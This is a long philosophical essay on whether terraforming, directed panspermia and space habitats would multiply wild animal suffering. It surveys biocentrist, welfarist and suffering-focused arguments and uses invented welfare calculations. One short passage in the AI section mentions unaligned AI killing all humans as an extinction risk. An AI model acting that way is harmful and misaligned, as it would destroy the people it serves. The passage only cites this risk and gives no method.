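# Spreading wild animal suffering through space expansion and terraforming

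## How life could be carried beyond Earth, and why animals are at issue

Terraforming means changing a planet so that Earth life, and eventually humans, can live there in the open. Mars is the obvious candidate. A Mars green enough for forests would probably also have insects in its soil, fish in its lakes and foxes in its undergrowth, living much as their relatives on Earth do. Foxes would starve in bad winters, fish would carry parasites, and many young animals would fall ill and die soon after birth. In *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?*, Tomasik (2014) objected to the view, held by some people, that a living Mars would still be plainly better than a dead one. He argued that many of the new animals would suffer enormously, and that future humans should look for more compassionate alternatives before creating ecosystems elsewhere.

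The same dispute applies to microbes that people might send to other stars, since animals could evolve from them over billions of years. It also applies to large settlements in space, whose builders might want some wildlife inside.

### The basic terms

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. A fox with a broken leg is in pain, but as far as anyone can tell, a pine with a broken branch is not. In *Towards Welfare Biology*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1995) pointed out that a creature might in principle perceive colours or touch without liking or disliking anything. Its welfare would be zero, because nothing could go well or badly for it. Ng reserved the term "affective sentients" for creatures with pleasant or unpleasant feelings, and these are the creatures that matter here.

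An animal's welfare is how good or bad its life is for the animal itself. Its net welfare is the good experiences minus the bad ones. Ng gave this a simple mathematical form. Let $a(t)$ stand for how good or bad the animal feels at time $t$, with zero as the neutral point. Over a life of length $T$, net welfare is then

$$W = \int_0^T a(t)\,dt$$

or, in words, the area of the curve above the neutral line minus the area below it. Take a young fish that spends ten hours feeling mildly content, at an intensity of 1, and then dies in distress at an intensity of −8. (The numbers are invented.) If dying takes half an hour, the net welfare of this short life is 10 − 4 = 6. If it takes two hours, the sum is 10 − 16 = −6. So the verdict can flip on a fact about dying fish that nobody has measured well.

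Adding up the welfare of every animal in a population assumes that pleasure and pain can be measured on one scale, and that the scale is the same for a fish and a fox. Ng thought that differences in kind between feelings are really differences in intensity, duration and side effects, though he granted that these are hard to measure. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, an unsigned draft paper, describes the rival view that no amount of pleasure can make up for certain agonies, such as burning alive in a wildfire.

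Wild animal suffering is the suffering that hunger, disease, parasites, predation, weather and injury cause animals living outside human control. The term covers a deer weakened by worms over a winter, but not a hen suffering in a cage. Someone can agree that wild animals suffer a great deal and still think that their enjoyment outweighs their suffering.

The remaining terms are names for moral views. Biocentrism is the view that living things have value in themselves, whether or not they can feel. For a biocentrist, a planet with only bacteria on it is better than a lifeless one. Welfarism is the view that only the well-being of sentient creatures has value in itself, so for a welfarist, contented otters would add value to the planet but bacteria would not. A suffering-focused view gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. Someone who holds a strong version might refuse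 to create a thousand contented otters if doing so meant that one more otter would die in agony.

Welfarism by itself doesn't settle whether to spread life. A welfarist has reason to spread life to a new world if they expect the animals there to be happy on the whole, and reason not to if they expect the opposite. For a suffering-focused welfarist, even more happiness than suffering in total may not be enough to justify it.

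### The routes off Earth

Terraforming would produce a biosphere, meaning all the life of a world and the surroundings that sustain it. York, in *The Ethics of Terraforming*, quotes a definition on which the final goal is an "uncontained planetary biosphere", so any animals would live in the open across the planet. Tomasik describes the usual order of arrival as hardy microbes, then perhaps plants, and eventually maybe animals. People could therefore stop partway, leaving Mars with lichens but no animals. If they did introduce animals, humans would be there too, since living there is the purpose of the project, and they would have chosen the species. This is only somewhat reassuring, because billions of people live on Earth and hardly any wild animals here have anyone looking after them.

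Directed panspermia is the deliberate sending of microbes to lifeless worlds so that they take hold and evolve. Microbes are the natural choice because, as Crick and Orgel noted in *Directed Panspermia* (1973), a rocket could carry vast numbers of them, they tolerate long cold storage without special equipment, and conditions on many planets would suit them better than "mice or men". No crew would need to travel, so Sivula (2022), in *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, considers seeding relatively cheap and possibly feasible before large settlements in space are. Animals would evolve much later, if at all, and the senders could not choose which ones. Mautner (1997), in *Directed Panspermia. 3. Strategies and Motivations for Seeding Star-Forming Clouds*, wanted to include simple multicellular organisms in the payload to speed up the evolution of higher life. Nobody would be there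 to look after whatever evolved, unless travellers from Earth happened to follow.

A space habitat is an artificial, enclosed settlement in space that may contain animals. Nautilus' *The Thorny Ethics of Making Alien Planets Habitable* (2024) contrasts such habitats, whose pressurised walls hold in their air, with terraformed planets. A habitat's managers would decide which species to bring aboard. If they brought rabbits, they could count them, treat the sick ones and limit births. These rabbits probably wouldn't be wild in any strict sense. They would be more like animals in a well-staffed park, or on a farm if the residents raised them for food. Of all the ways to carry life beyond Earth, this one puts keepers nearest to the animals, but the keepers might not care about the animals' welfare, and residents who want an authentic forest may also want hawks that prey on the rabbits.

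Life could also spread by accident, because a spacecraft can carry microbes that nobody meant to send. The Outer Space Treaty, the main international agreement on activity in space, requires states to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds. Sivula describes the usual precaution, which is to clean and sterilise the hardware. Crick and Orgel mention the astrophysicist Thomas Gold's suggestion that life on Earth might itself descend from microbes in the garbage of earlier visitors. If microbes from a spacecraft survived somewhere and evolved into animals, those animals would be as alone as the descendants of a deliberate seeding, and people on Earth might never know they existed.

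Tomasik adds that future people might also simulate wildlife in virtual worlds, for entertainment or research, which would not require a planet. If the simulations were detailed enough, the animals in them might suffer too.

### How the worry arose

Directed panspermia entered the scientific literature as a theory that life on Earth might have begun with microbes sent by another civilization. The molecular biologist Francis Crick and the chemist Leslie Orgel presented the idea in 1971 at a conference on communication with extraterrestrial intelligence in Soviet Armenia, according to Scientific American's *The Origins of Directed Panspermia*, and published it two years later. They argued that if humans could soon seed a lifeless planet, an older society could have seeded Earth. They thought the evidence was too weak to say how probable this was.

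Crick and Orgel guessed that humans might send microbes to other planets to show off their technology or, more likely, out of "some form of missionary zeal". They closed by warning that "under no circumstances should we risk infecting other planets at the present time", because people did not yet know how likely life is to develop on other planets and should find out first. They did not give what the microbes' descendants might feel as a reason for caution.

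In a 1979 paper, Michael Mautner and Greg Matloff turned the hypothesis into a plan for humans to seed the universe with life, and tried to assess it technically and ethically. Mautner later developed an ethics in which propagating life is the central human purpose. He also coordinated a Society for Life in Space, whose stated aim was to design and launch seeding missions by 2050, according to Centauri Dreams' *Directed Panspermia* (2010).

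Concern for wild animals developed separately. In 1995 Ng called for a "welfare biology", a science of how well living things fare. It would study which species can feel, whether their lives are good or bad on balance, and whether anyone could improve them. He insisted that these were questions of fact, which a biologist could study without recommending any action. He also offered an evolutionary model that suggested their lives are bad on balance. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, later corrected the model and reached a less pessimistic conclusion. In *Yew-Kwang Ng on Wild-Animal Suffering* (2015), Ng told the website Reducing Suffering that he ranked the 1995 paper above all his economics work combined for its potential to reduce suffering.

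In essays from the 2010s, Tomasik connected Ng's worry about nature on Earth with Mautner's programme, which would copy the problem to other worlds if Ng is right. Philosophers began discussing this in journals a few years later. O'Brien (2021), in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, argued that suffering would predictably prevail on a seeded planet and that the senders could not meet their duties to the creatures they had brought into existence. Sivula (2022) concluded that seeding could be extremely good or extremely bad, and that humanity should hold off until more is known from research.

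Soryl and Sandberg (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, went further and called for a temporary moratorium. Sandberg says in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos* that one of them leans towards biocentrism and the other towards welfarism, so their agreement on waiting doesn't rest on a shared theory of value. Some enthusiasts for interstellar flight were not persuaded. The reviewer at Centauri Dreams found the concern for future sentient beings "abstract in the extreme" and doubted that it would stop anyone serious about seeding. The reviewer thought that discovering life is already common around other stars would be a much better reason to stop.

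### Where AI comes in

AI could change who goes into space and how soon. Tomasik expects that, in the long run, most agents originating from Earth will be robots and other artificial minds. Machines that can design spacecraft and run them without crews could speed up projects that would otherwise take humans centuries. Faster expansion could mean more terraformed planets with animals on them, but a civilization made up mostly of machines might never terraform anything, because machines don't need forests or breathable air.

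AI could also look after the animals. A planet has far too many wild animals for human wardens to follow, but a system that could track disease, supply food and control births across a continent would make the task at least conceivable. Whether it did this would depend on its instructions. Aligned AI does what the people who control it intend, so it will not necessarily protect animals. If settlers want a forest with wolves and starving deer, an aligned system will create it.

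AI might also kill all humans before any of this happens. Sivula lists unaligned AI among the dangers to human survival, along with engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction would stop humans from terraforming Mars, but microbes already on their way to another star would keep going, and AI systems that outlived humanity might use planets for their own purposes. Supporters of seeding can treat the danger as a reason to hurry, because humans can't launch probes once they are extinct. People who fear the suffering have a reason to wait, called option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Humanity can still decide to seed a planet later, but it has no practical way to remove life from a planet a hundred light years away.

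There are roughly three views on these possibilities. Mautner and other biocentrists hold that life is worth spreading and that a universe with more of it is better. Tomasik and O'Brien expect spreading life would multiply suffering. Others think a civilization powerful enough to remake planets would also relieve the suffering of the animals on them, perhaps with AI's help.

Part of the disagreement is about value and would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. A biocentrist can grant that most animals on a seeded world would have bad lives and still prefer that world to a lifeless one. Other parts are factual. They depend on whether suffering outweighs happiness in the wild, and whether it would do so on a planet where evolution started over. They also depend on whether many animals would ever leave Earth or whether most of what is sent would be machines and microbes, and on whether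 people with the power to help wild animals on other worlds would want to use it. If nobody can answer these questions yet, a further question is whether it is better to wait for answers or to send life out while there is still someone to send it.

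## The case for spreading life

Life on Earth will end even if nobody harms it, because the Sun is slowly getting hotter. On the estimates that Sivula uses, the planet will stay habitable for another 1 to 3.5 billion years. Many people feel it would be a great pity if life had not spread elsewhere by then. Supporters of spreading life have tried to turn this feeling into arguments, but they value different things. Some care about the chemistry that living things share, and others about whole ecosystems. A few are welfarists who hope that life on new worlds would be happy.

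### Mautner's ethics of gene-and-protein life

In *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space*, Mautner compares two of his own positions with traditional biocentrism, which tends to favour conserving existing species. Biotic ethics value the process shared by all known cells, in which DNA codes for proteins that help copy the DNA. Panbiotic ethics also aim for as much of this gene-and-protein life as possible, wherever it can survive. Someone who only wanted the process to continue might be satisfied with a few well-protected colonies of bacteria, while a panbiotic ethicist would want to turn asteroids into living matter.

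Mautner measures the amount of life by its mass and by how long it lasts. If $B(t)$ is the mass of all living matter at time $t$, the quantity to maximise is

$$\text{BIOTA} = \int B(t)\,dt$$

taken over the habitable lifetime of the universe. (The name stands for "biomass integrated over time available", and the unit is the kilogram-year.) He estimates that the carbon-rich asteroids could become 6 × 10²⁰ kg of living matter. Over the Sun's remaining five billion years, that would make 3 × 10³⁰ kilogram-years. The same asteroids could support about six thousand trillion people, if each person needs 100,000 kg of other living things. He also works out an extreme case in which our descendants gradually convert all the galaxy's ordinary matter into life and use some of it for energy. The galaxy would then hold only about ten billion people at a time, but for 10³⁷ years, and the total comes to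 3 × 10⁴⁸ kilogram-years. So panbiotic ethics don't necessarily call for crowding, and Mautner himself would rather have life last as long as possible.

The formula resembles Ng's formula for net welfare but uses kilograms instead of feelings. A deer with worms therefore counts for as much as a healthy deer of the same weight, and the weight of the worms adds slightly to the total. Mautner writes that the quality of future life matters and that people may wish to maximise conscious life, but the measure includes neither consideration. The paper does not discuss animal suffering.

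He grants that all ethics are subjective, and looks to science for support rather than proof. Even the simplest cell coordinates thousands of complex molecules, and no cell could exist if the laws of physics did not happen to fit together as they do. All life on Earth descends from a common ancestor, and people readily feel closer to a cactus than to a rock. These are decent reasons to find life precious.

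His argument about purpose is weaker. Organisms behave as if they were trying to survive and reproduce, so he concludes that survival and reproduction are in effect the purpose of life. Humans, as living things, share that purpose and, in his view, ought to help life continue. But a river behaves as if it were trying to reach the sea, and nobody infers a duty to help it get there. He also holds that no finite benefit could justify endangering all life, because the risk is infinite, but his own estimates of how much life the universe could hold are finite.

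In practice Mautner would seed a few hundred solar systems and leave hundreds of billions of others untouched. Some descendants of the seeded organisms might become intelligent and carry life further, which would give human endeavours "a cosmic purpose" (Mautner, 2014, *Astroecology and the future of life*). He writes that biological life would be gone if robots replaced humans, so control must stay with organic beings. His measure would give no value to a galaxy full of machines, even if they were contented.

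### Valuing whole living worlds

Someone can value life without measuring its value by mass. In *Greening the Universe*, Owe (2022) defends ecocentrism, the view that the highest value lies in the whole system of life on Earth, including its rocks, rivers and long history. She also thinks the well-being of individual organisms has value in itself, which makes her a value pluralist, someone who recognises several basic values that may conflict. Because nobody knows what people will value in the far future, she considers it safer to start from a broad list of values than to rely on intelligence or pleasure alone.

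Her argument for going into space has three parts. First, life confined to one planet is exposed to any catastrophe there, and the warming Sun will eventually destroy it anyway. Second, a forest or an animal is worth no less if it exists later or farther away, so the vast time and space beyond Earth matter a great deal. Third, it is better for life to flourish than merely to persist. For this last reason she departs from Mautner's method, since microbes on a bare planet would have to start over, whereas terraforming or large built habitats could bring a working ecosystem.

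Owe lists minimising suffering in these "Earth reproductions" among the challenges to solve, though she doesn't say how. She also asks that the needs of every party in such a system be met roughly equally. It is hard to see how a wild ecosystem could do that. If a pair of frogs lays thousands of eggs in a pond of fixed size, nearly all the young have to die before breeding, however well the designers choose the species. Following her principle would mean excluding most of the nature she wants to reproduce, or managing it heavily.

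Christopher McKay, a planetary scientist, has argued since the 1980s for bringing Mars to life. Owe counts a 2014 paper he wrote with Richard Randolph among the forerunners of her own case. Its title sums up the ideal as "protecting and expanding the richness and diversity of life", with protection first. Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Directed Panspermia* (2022) describes a later paper in which McKay, Paul Davies and Simon Worden would forbid sending Earth life to any planet that already has its own. They recognise that nobody can prove a planet lifeless, and they consider safeguards such as a "kill switch" for the life sent there. If life turned out to be extremely rare, though, humans could seed barren worlds as a kind of gift to the galaxy. Mautner is less worried about native life. He expects that microbes from Earth might merge with any local life they met, and that life would benefit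 either way.

The astrobiologist Charles Cockell tries to show directly that a living planet is worth more than a lifeless one. In Sivula's retelling, he asks which of the two you would create if you had to create one, and which you would destroy if you had to destroy one. Cockell expects most people to create the living world and destroy the lifeless one, and he's probably right. But destroying an inhabited planet kills its inhabitants, and one can object to that without thinking that anybody ought to have created them. The choice of which to create depends on what people picture. They might easily choose a planet of moss and bacteria over bare rock, but some would presumably hesitate if the planet also had frogs, and Cockell's question doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

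Valuing nature as a whole isn't always a reason to seed other planets with life, either. Sivula cites the philosopher Holmes Rolston, who thinks Jupiter, like a jumping spider, is a project of nature with its own integrity. Someone who agrees may want to leave lifeless planets alone.

### Sivula's favourable case

Sivula puts the supporters' reasoning into an orderly argument, which he calls the favourable case. It has four premises:

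1. Earth can sustain life for 1 to 3.5 billion more years, but life could last much longer in other solar systems.
2. Life is valuable in itself, or at least it is better that life exists than that it doesn't.
3. Life may be rare in our galaxy.
4. Humanity may not last, and if it dies out, the chance to spread life probably goes with it.

He concludes that humanity has a prima facie duty to spread life, meaning a duty that holds unless something weightier stands against it.

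The first premise is the least controversial. New stars are still forming, a star like the Sun could support life for at least six billion years, and some red dwarfs, which are small, dim stars, can shine for trillions. The third premise matters because seeding would add little to a galaxy already full of life. Sivula doesn't need to be certain that life is rare, because if the survival of life is valuable enough, even a modest chance that all life is on Earth gives seeding a large expected value (the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability). The fourth premise is why he doesn't think it obvious that humans can put the matter off for a billion years.

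The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which Sivula supports with a version of the Last Man, a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Routley. The last woman alive knows that every living thing on Earth will die out painlessly after her death. She could save some fragments of life with a fair amount of effort, but she decides not to bother. Her decision harms no human, yet Sivula expects most people to think she still acted wrongly, which suggests they believe life has a value that doesn't depend on humans. Attfield, an environmental philosopher, argues similarly that if our effects on other species still matter once humans are extinct, a purely human-centred ethics can't explain why.

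The example makes it hard to believe that only humans matter, but it helps much less with wild animal suffering, because Sivula stipulates a painless end and doesn't describe the survivors' lives. Suppose the woman in the example could save only a lake of fish whose young nearly all starve within days of hatching. A biocentrist would probably still blame her for letting the fish die, while a welfarist might think she had done them a kindness, and the original example gives neither of them a reason to change their mind.

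Sivula anticipates the reply that people owe protection only to nature they have endangered themselves. He imagines lava about to cover an island of rare plants and animals. Many people would want to rescue some of them, although humans didn't cause the eruption. Conservationists already do something similar when they move a species threatened by climate change to a safer place, as they have with the Florida torreya, a rare conifer. Sivula argues that seeding differs from these rescues only in scale, and that scale makes no moral difference. But the island rescue saves plants and animals that already exist, whereas a probe full of bacteria saves none of the species people usually have in mind and instead starts a process that may produce new ones.

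The strength of the case depends on what has value and on how common life is, so Sivula combines the two in a grid. Anthropocentrism is the view that only humans have value in themselves. Strong biocentrism gives such value to every living thing. What he calls weak biocentrism covers the ground in between, including views on which only complex or sentient creatures count. In outline, his verdicts on seeding are these:

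| | Life is rare | Only primitive life is common | Life of every kind is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropocentrism** | Little reason to seed | Little reason | Little reason |
| **Weak biocentrism** | Good reason | Good reason, if complex life would follow | Little reason, unless life from Earth is special |
| **Strong biocentrism** | Extremely strong reason | Good reason, if diversity matters | Unclear |

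The bottom-right cell is unclear because strong biocentrists could disagree. One might see no point in adding to a galaxy already full of valuable things, while another might hold that more is always better. The exception in the middle row is originism, which gives special importance to life that shares our ancestry. An originist might want to save Earth's branch of life out of something like family feeling, however many other branches existed.

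Seeding does no serious harm anywhere in the grid. At worst, Sivula notes, it wastes resources. But the grid sorts views only by which beings have value and leaves out how their lives go. Someone who valued only sentient creatures would fall in the middle row and find good reason to create them, even if most were miserable. On its own, the grid therefore makes seeding look much safer than it is, though Sivula addresses the omission later in the paper, as an objection.

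### Betting on an uncertain value

Sivula also argues that people unsure how to value extra life have reason to favour seeding. He considers three views: that more life is always better, that it is better but with diminishing returns, and that it makes no difference. Seeding does good on the first two views and costs some money on the third, so anyone who finds all three at least somewhat plausible has a lot to gain from it and little to lose. He adds that no reasonable view forbids creating new life, other things being equal.

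Those last words set suffering aside. A fourth view is that a biosphere with enough suffering in it is worse than no biosphere, and that a seeded planet would probably turn out like this. Suppose, purely for illustration, that seeding is worth +10 if more life is always better, +3 if the returns diminish, −1 if extra life makes no difference, and −10 on the fourth view. Someone who gives the four views probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 gets

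$$0.4(10) + 0.2(3) + 0.2(-1) + 0.2(-10) = +2.4$$

and should seed. Someone else might swap the first and last probabilities and get

$$0.2(10) + 0.2(3) + 0.2(-1) + 0.4(-10) = -1.6$$

and should not. If the two middle probabilities stay at 0.2, the answer changes sign when the fourth view reaches 0.32. At 0.35, for example, a person would still think it likelier that extra life is good (0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45) than that a planet full of suffering is worse than none (0.35), and yet have reason not to seed.

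The sums are less precise than they look, because they depend on a unit of value meaning the same on every view, so that a welfarist's −10 exactly cancels a biocentrist's +10. But the biocentrist counts living things and the welfarist counts feelings, and neither view provides a way to convert between the two. If the bad outcome is −30 instead of −10, the first person's total drops from +2.4 to −1.6, even though she thinks each view is as likely as before. One could rescale each view's numbers so that the gap between its best and worst option is the same. That would treat the views equally, but it would also treat a little wasted money on the third view as seriously as a planet of suffering on the fourth. A cautious person might also reject spreading life even at +2.4, because nobody could undo it if it went wrong.

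Sivula's argument shows that someone who ignores the value of life is probably too confident. It can't show that seeding is the safe choice, because that depends on how likely suffering is to prevail on a new world and how heavily that suffering should count against the value of life.

### Happiness on new worlds and motives at home

A welfarist can support spreading life without giving bacteria any value. Classical utilitarians want the greatest possible total of happiness minus suffering, and a new planet has room for many happy creatures. According to *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo argued in a 2023 paper that utilitarians should consider terraforming for this reason. The beings he had in mind might include nonhumans quite unlike today's animals. *A longtermist case for directed panspermia* applies longtermism, the view that we should judge actions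 by their effects on future beings as well as present ones. It describes seeding as a "biotic hedge" in case humanity fails to prevent a catastrophe that wipes out all life on Earth.

Creating more lives strengthens this argument only if those lives are good. Even a welfarist who expects them to be good may question why the animals should be wild. A habitat with plenty of food and no predators looks like a better way to produce contented rabbits than a planet left to evolution. The welfarist case is therefore strongest for carefully managed worlds and weakest for sending microbes to a planet that nobody will ever visit. Critics add that a creator may owe an animal more than a life barely worth living.

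Other reasons to spread life concern humans, and the most familiar is refuge. In *Ethics and Space*, McLean quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as doubting that humans will survive another thousand years "unless we spread into space". A settlement on Mars might provide a refuge if it could feed itself without help from Earth. It would need crops, soil microbes and probably some insects, but settlers could survive without wolves. Owe would object that people need the rest of nature for more than food, and that it would be bad to spread a lonelier way of being human. She may well be right that settlers would miss the rest of nature, though a garden might be enough for many of them.

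Seeding a planet around another star wouldn't give humans a refuge, since nobody could get there. Sivula therefore finds only weak human-centred support for directed panspermia, and *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* likewise concludes that such missions need a justification independent of human well-being. The remaining human-centred reasons are mostly meaning and adventure. People might seed planets because it's hard, because they feel alone in the universe, or because taking part in something that outlasts the Sun would make their lives feel more significant. They could get these satisfactions at launch, long before anyone knew whether the mission had worked.

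Such motives are respectable and have driven a good deal of exploration. But acting on them benefits the senders and may harm animals that don't exist yet. The senders' sense of purpose is a welcome extra if the animals would live well, but it is hard to see how some people's feeling of cosmic significance could make up for most of the animals starving.

### Whether the value of life can outweigh suffering

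Supporters' boldest answer is that a living galaxy would be better than a dead one even if it contained more suffering than happiness. Sivula sketches this position without defending it. He thinks it could persuade only value pluralists who place a very high value on the existence of life. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* reports that no one seems to have defended it openly while acknowledging the suffering involved, although several writers hold views that imply it.

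Most people accept some suffering for the sake of things other than pleasure, such as knowledge or freedom. Someone who thinks the history of life on Earth was worth having, despite harms such as parasitism, could reasonably think the same about a history of life elsewhere.

How well the position holds up depends on whether the value of life grows along with the suffering. The following figures are invented, and nobody has offered a way to find real ones. If a living planet's existence has a fixed value of 100, and each million years of animal life there adds 1 unit more suffering than happiness, the net suffering cancels that value after 100 million years. Animals have lived on Earth for more than 500 million years. If each million years of life instead adds 2 units of value, the value always exceeds the net suffering, but the case then depends entirely on life adding value faster than it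 adds net suffering. The main appeal of spreading life is that it could continue elsewhere for billions of years, but for a pluralist who gives life's existence a fixed value, the outcome gets worse the longer life lasts.

A pluralist might also get much of the value of spreading life without the suffering. If life is valuable in itself, a Mars covered in moss and lichen already has that value, and stopping there would avoid the hardest objection. Mautner would lose little, since he measures life by its mass, although he also hopes for conscious life. Owe would lose more, because she values diversity and the experiences of many kinds of creature. This compromise is possible only if someone stays to manage the planet, which rules it out for microbes sent to another star.

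*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* makes two main replies. The first is that nobody can measure a good such as meaning, least of all on the same scale as suffering. This is true, but it is equally a problem for confident claims that the suffering is too great. The second is that it seems presumptuous and unkind to decide that an animal ought to exist for the sake of something unrelated to how its life feels. This is a strong objection to anyone who claims to be doing the animals a favour, but Mautner doesn't claim that. He thinks the universe would be better with more life in it, which could be true even if it were bad for many of the creatures. He would then be using them for an end they don't share, which some people will find worse than claiming to do them a favour.

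Sivula's *Long-term Future and Non-anthropocentric Value* (2025), in a passage quoted in the same paper, suggests a more modest objection. Suffering is a "known bad", whereas the value of organisms, ecosystems or the survival of Earth's life is only a "plausible good", so it could be reckless to risk vast amounts of suffering to promote that good. People can accept this objection without abandoning biocentrism. Owe herself wants to minimise suffering, while many people who share that aim don't believe that ecosystems have value in themselves. Supporters can answer that a doubtful good may still be worth pursuing if it's large enough. But as before, they have no way to weigh that good against the suffering, and they are now also less sure that the good is real than that the suffering is bad.

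Sivula advises holding off for now, but he would find the case for seeding robust if people could be reasonably confident that life is rare, that seeding would not seriously threaten life elsewhere, and that suffering would probably not dominate on the seeded planets. His later work keeps this advice but broadens the reasons in favour of seeding. In the 2025 article, he asks longtermists to consider ecosystems and all forms of life, as well as humans and sentient animals. In his dissertation, *Essays in space ethics*, Sivula (2025) finds "compelling reasons" to safeguard Earth's life by seeding, whether one wants to create more of what is valuable or to conserve what already exists. He still argues for caution because of the risks to native life and of suffering, which he finds more serious than the complaints that a seeded biosphere would be unnatural or would spoil a lifeless planet.

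## The case that spreading life would multiply suffering

Animals on a new world would exist only because people had put them there or had started the process that produced them. Opponents of spreading life think this gives the people responsible a great deal to answer for. Their argument has four premises:

1. A new biosphere may produce sentient animals.
2. If it does, many of them will suffer severely.
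3. Creating such lives on that scale is wrong unless something justifies it.
4. Nothing that anyone has offered so far does justify it.

They conclude that people shouldn't create new biospheres, at least until someone comes up with a better justification.

The factual premises are fairly modest. The argument requires only a real chance that microbes sent to a distant planet would evolve into beings that can feel, and releasing foxes on a terraformed Mars would put such beings there directly. The second premise is only that *many* animals would suffer severely, which is compatible with most of them being happy. The moral premises are more contentious, and the critics don't all defend them in the same way.

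### Who makes the argument

Theologians have long asked why a good God would create a world with so much cruelty. Tomasik puts a version of this question to future humans, who would be the creators this time. He also thinks Mautner's appeal to the purpose of life confuses what living things collectively bring about with the goals a person would choose after reflection.

Horta and Rozas (2024), in *Animals and Longtermism*, expect wild animal suffering to spread mainly through indifference, as a side effect of projects with other aims. They give a small precedent from 2019, when an Israeli spacecraft carrying tardigrades, which are tiny and extremely hardy animals, crashed on the Moon, though the tardigrades could not have thrived there. Catia Faria, quoted in *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, says that if people remain indifferent to wild animals, a terraformed planet would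 very probably contain at least as much suffering as Earth does now. The same paper quotes Marko Kovic, who says the suffering of wildlife "has not really improved at all" over the Earth's history and would therefore expect it to be a constant feature of new worlds too.

Some critics mention wild animals only briefly, as part of a wider worry. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, groups a 2018 paper by Torres with the work of Tomasik and Kovic, as arguments that space colonization could cause suffering on an astronomical scale. Soryl and Sandberg focus on directed panspermia and think the moral *risk* of such suffering is serious enough to justify a pause. O'Brien goes furthest, because he appeals to the duties of those who send life to other worlds as well as to the expected suffering.

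*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, the unsigned draft that collects many of these passages, is almost certainly by Jim Buhler. He has said in an online discussion that he works on preventing bad futures in space for animals. In another comment, he says the fifth section of his own paper draft argues that evolution selects directly for suffering, partly because punishment often motivates behaviour better than reward does. The fifth section of the unsigned draft makes the same argument on the same grounds. The paper doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal.

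### Adding up welfare

The most familiar way to defend the moral premises is to add up the welfare of everyone affected. Let $p$ be the probability that a seeded planet produces sentient animals, $N$ the number that would then ever live, and $w$ their average net welfare. Treating these as single best estimates, the expected welfare from seeding is

$$V = p \times N \times w$$

Neither $p$ nor $N$ can be negative, so $w$ alone determines whether the result is good or bad. With the invented values $p$ = 0.01, $N$ = 10¹⁸ and $w$ = −1, seeding has an expected value of −10¹⁶. If $w$ is +1 instead, the expected value is +10¹⁶. The huge number of animals therefore raises the stakes equally for critics and supporters of seeding. A critic who relies only on this calculation would have to support panspermia if wild lives turned out to be good on balance.

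Horta and Rozas think that wild animals' lives aren't good on balance, mainly because so many die young. In a stable population, an average of one offspring per parent reaches adulthood, so a species with huge broods loses nearly all of them. This may not settle the matter, because a few long, happy lives might make up for many short, bad ones. Suppose two fish produce 1,000 hatchlings, all of them able to feel. Within days, 998 starve, and each of their lives has a welfare value of −1 unit. If the two survivors' lives are worth 600 units each, the brood's total is 1,200 − 998 = +202. If they are worth only 400 units each, the total is 800 − 998 = −198. Someone who judges by total welfare should be glad that the first brood existed and sorry that the second did, although 998 fish starve in both.

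Gottlieb also discusses averagism, the view that the value of an outcome is the average welfare of everyone in it. On this view, even the first brood may make things worse, because its members average only 0.202 units each and would lower the average of a happier world. But averagism fits poorly with a concern about suffering, because it can imply that adding a few miserable creatures is better than adding a much larger number of mildly happy ones, if the larger group would lower the average more.

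### Agony that nothing makes up for

In Ursula Le Guin's story about the city of Omelas, the happiness of most inhabitants depends on the perpetual agony of one child. Creating such a city would presumably produce more happiness than suffering, since the happy citizens far outnumber the child, but many people would still refuse to do it. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* uses the case to argue that even a guaranteed surplus of pleasure over suffering isn't enough to justify creating a population.

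People who refuse to let animals' pleasure offset their suffering may think that one creature's pleasure can't make up for another's agony, because a different creature enjoys it. Or they may think that some agonies, such as burning alive, are so bad that no pleasure makes up for them, even within a single life. Someone who holds only the first view could accept that a fox's good years outweigh its own painful death, but would deny that they outweigh its littermate's.

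Omelas is an imperfect model of a seeded planet. Its citizens could presumably free the child, and the story is disturbing partly because they don't, whereas nobody on a seeded planet would be holding the starving fish captive. Still, the survivors in a crowded pond live on food that the others didn't get, so they also depend to some degree on the victims. The proportions are far worse, with 998 victims and two beneficiaries in the invented brood, so someone could agree to create Omelas and still refuse to create the planet.

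A strict version of the view ranks outcomes by how much extreme agony they contain and uses everything else only to break ties. This is hard to accept, because it would seem to forbid having children, any of whom might die in a fire. A milder version gives agony a very large but finite weight, so that a minute of burning might need a million minutes of contentment to offset it. This version still requires weighing agony against happiness, and nobody knows how to settle on the right weight. But the greater the weight, the happier the rest of nature must be for seeding to look acceptable, and animals would probably burn in many wildfires on a planet they inhabited for hundreds of millions of years.

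### What creators owe their creatures

O'Brien's other argument doesn't require anyone to weigh the fish that starve against the fish that live. *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* draws on procreative ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with having children, and the argument is non-consequentialist, which means that an act can be wrong even if its overall results are good. Filled in, the reasoning goes something like this:

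1. Anyone who deliberately brings a sentient creature into existence has duties to it that a bystander doesn't have.
2. One of these is to give it a reasonable chance of flourishing.
3. It is wrong to create a creature if you can tell in advance that you won't be able to meet your duties to it.
4. People who seed a planet in the hope that a complex biosphere will evolve are the creators of any sentient animals that result.
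5. They can't give those animals a reasonable chance of flourishing. They will have died long before the animals exist, and natural selection will predictably produce a great deal of suffering.
6. So it is wrong to seed the planet.

The third step works like the ethics of promising. Someone who promises to feed a neighbour's cat, knowing that she is flying abroad that evening, has already done something wrong, even if the cat turns out to be fine. The second step sets a much higher standard than a positive sum. In the first brood the total was +202, but any given hatchling had a 0.2% chance of growing up. A person who had set up the pond could hardly say that she gave each of them a reasonable chance. (If some of the hatchlings died before they could feel anything, she would owe those ones nothing, and the odds for the rest would improve.)

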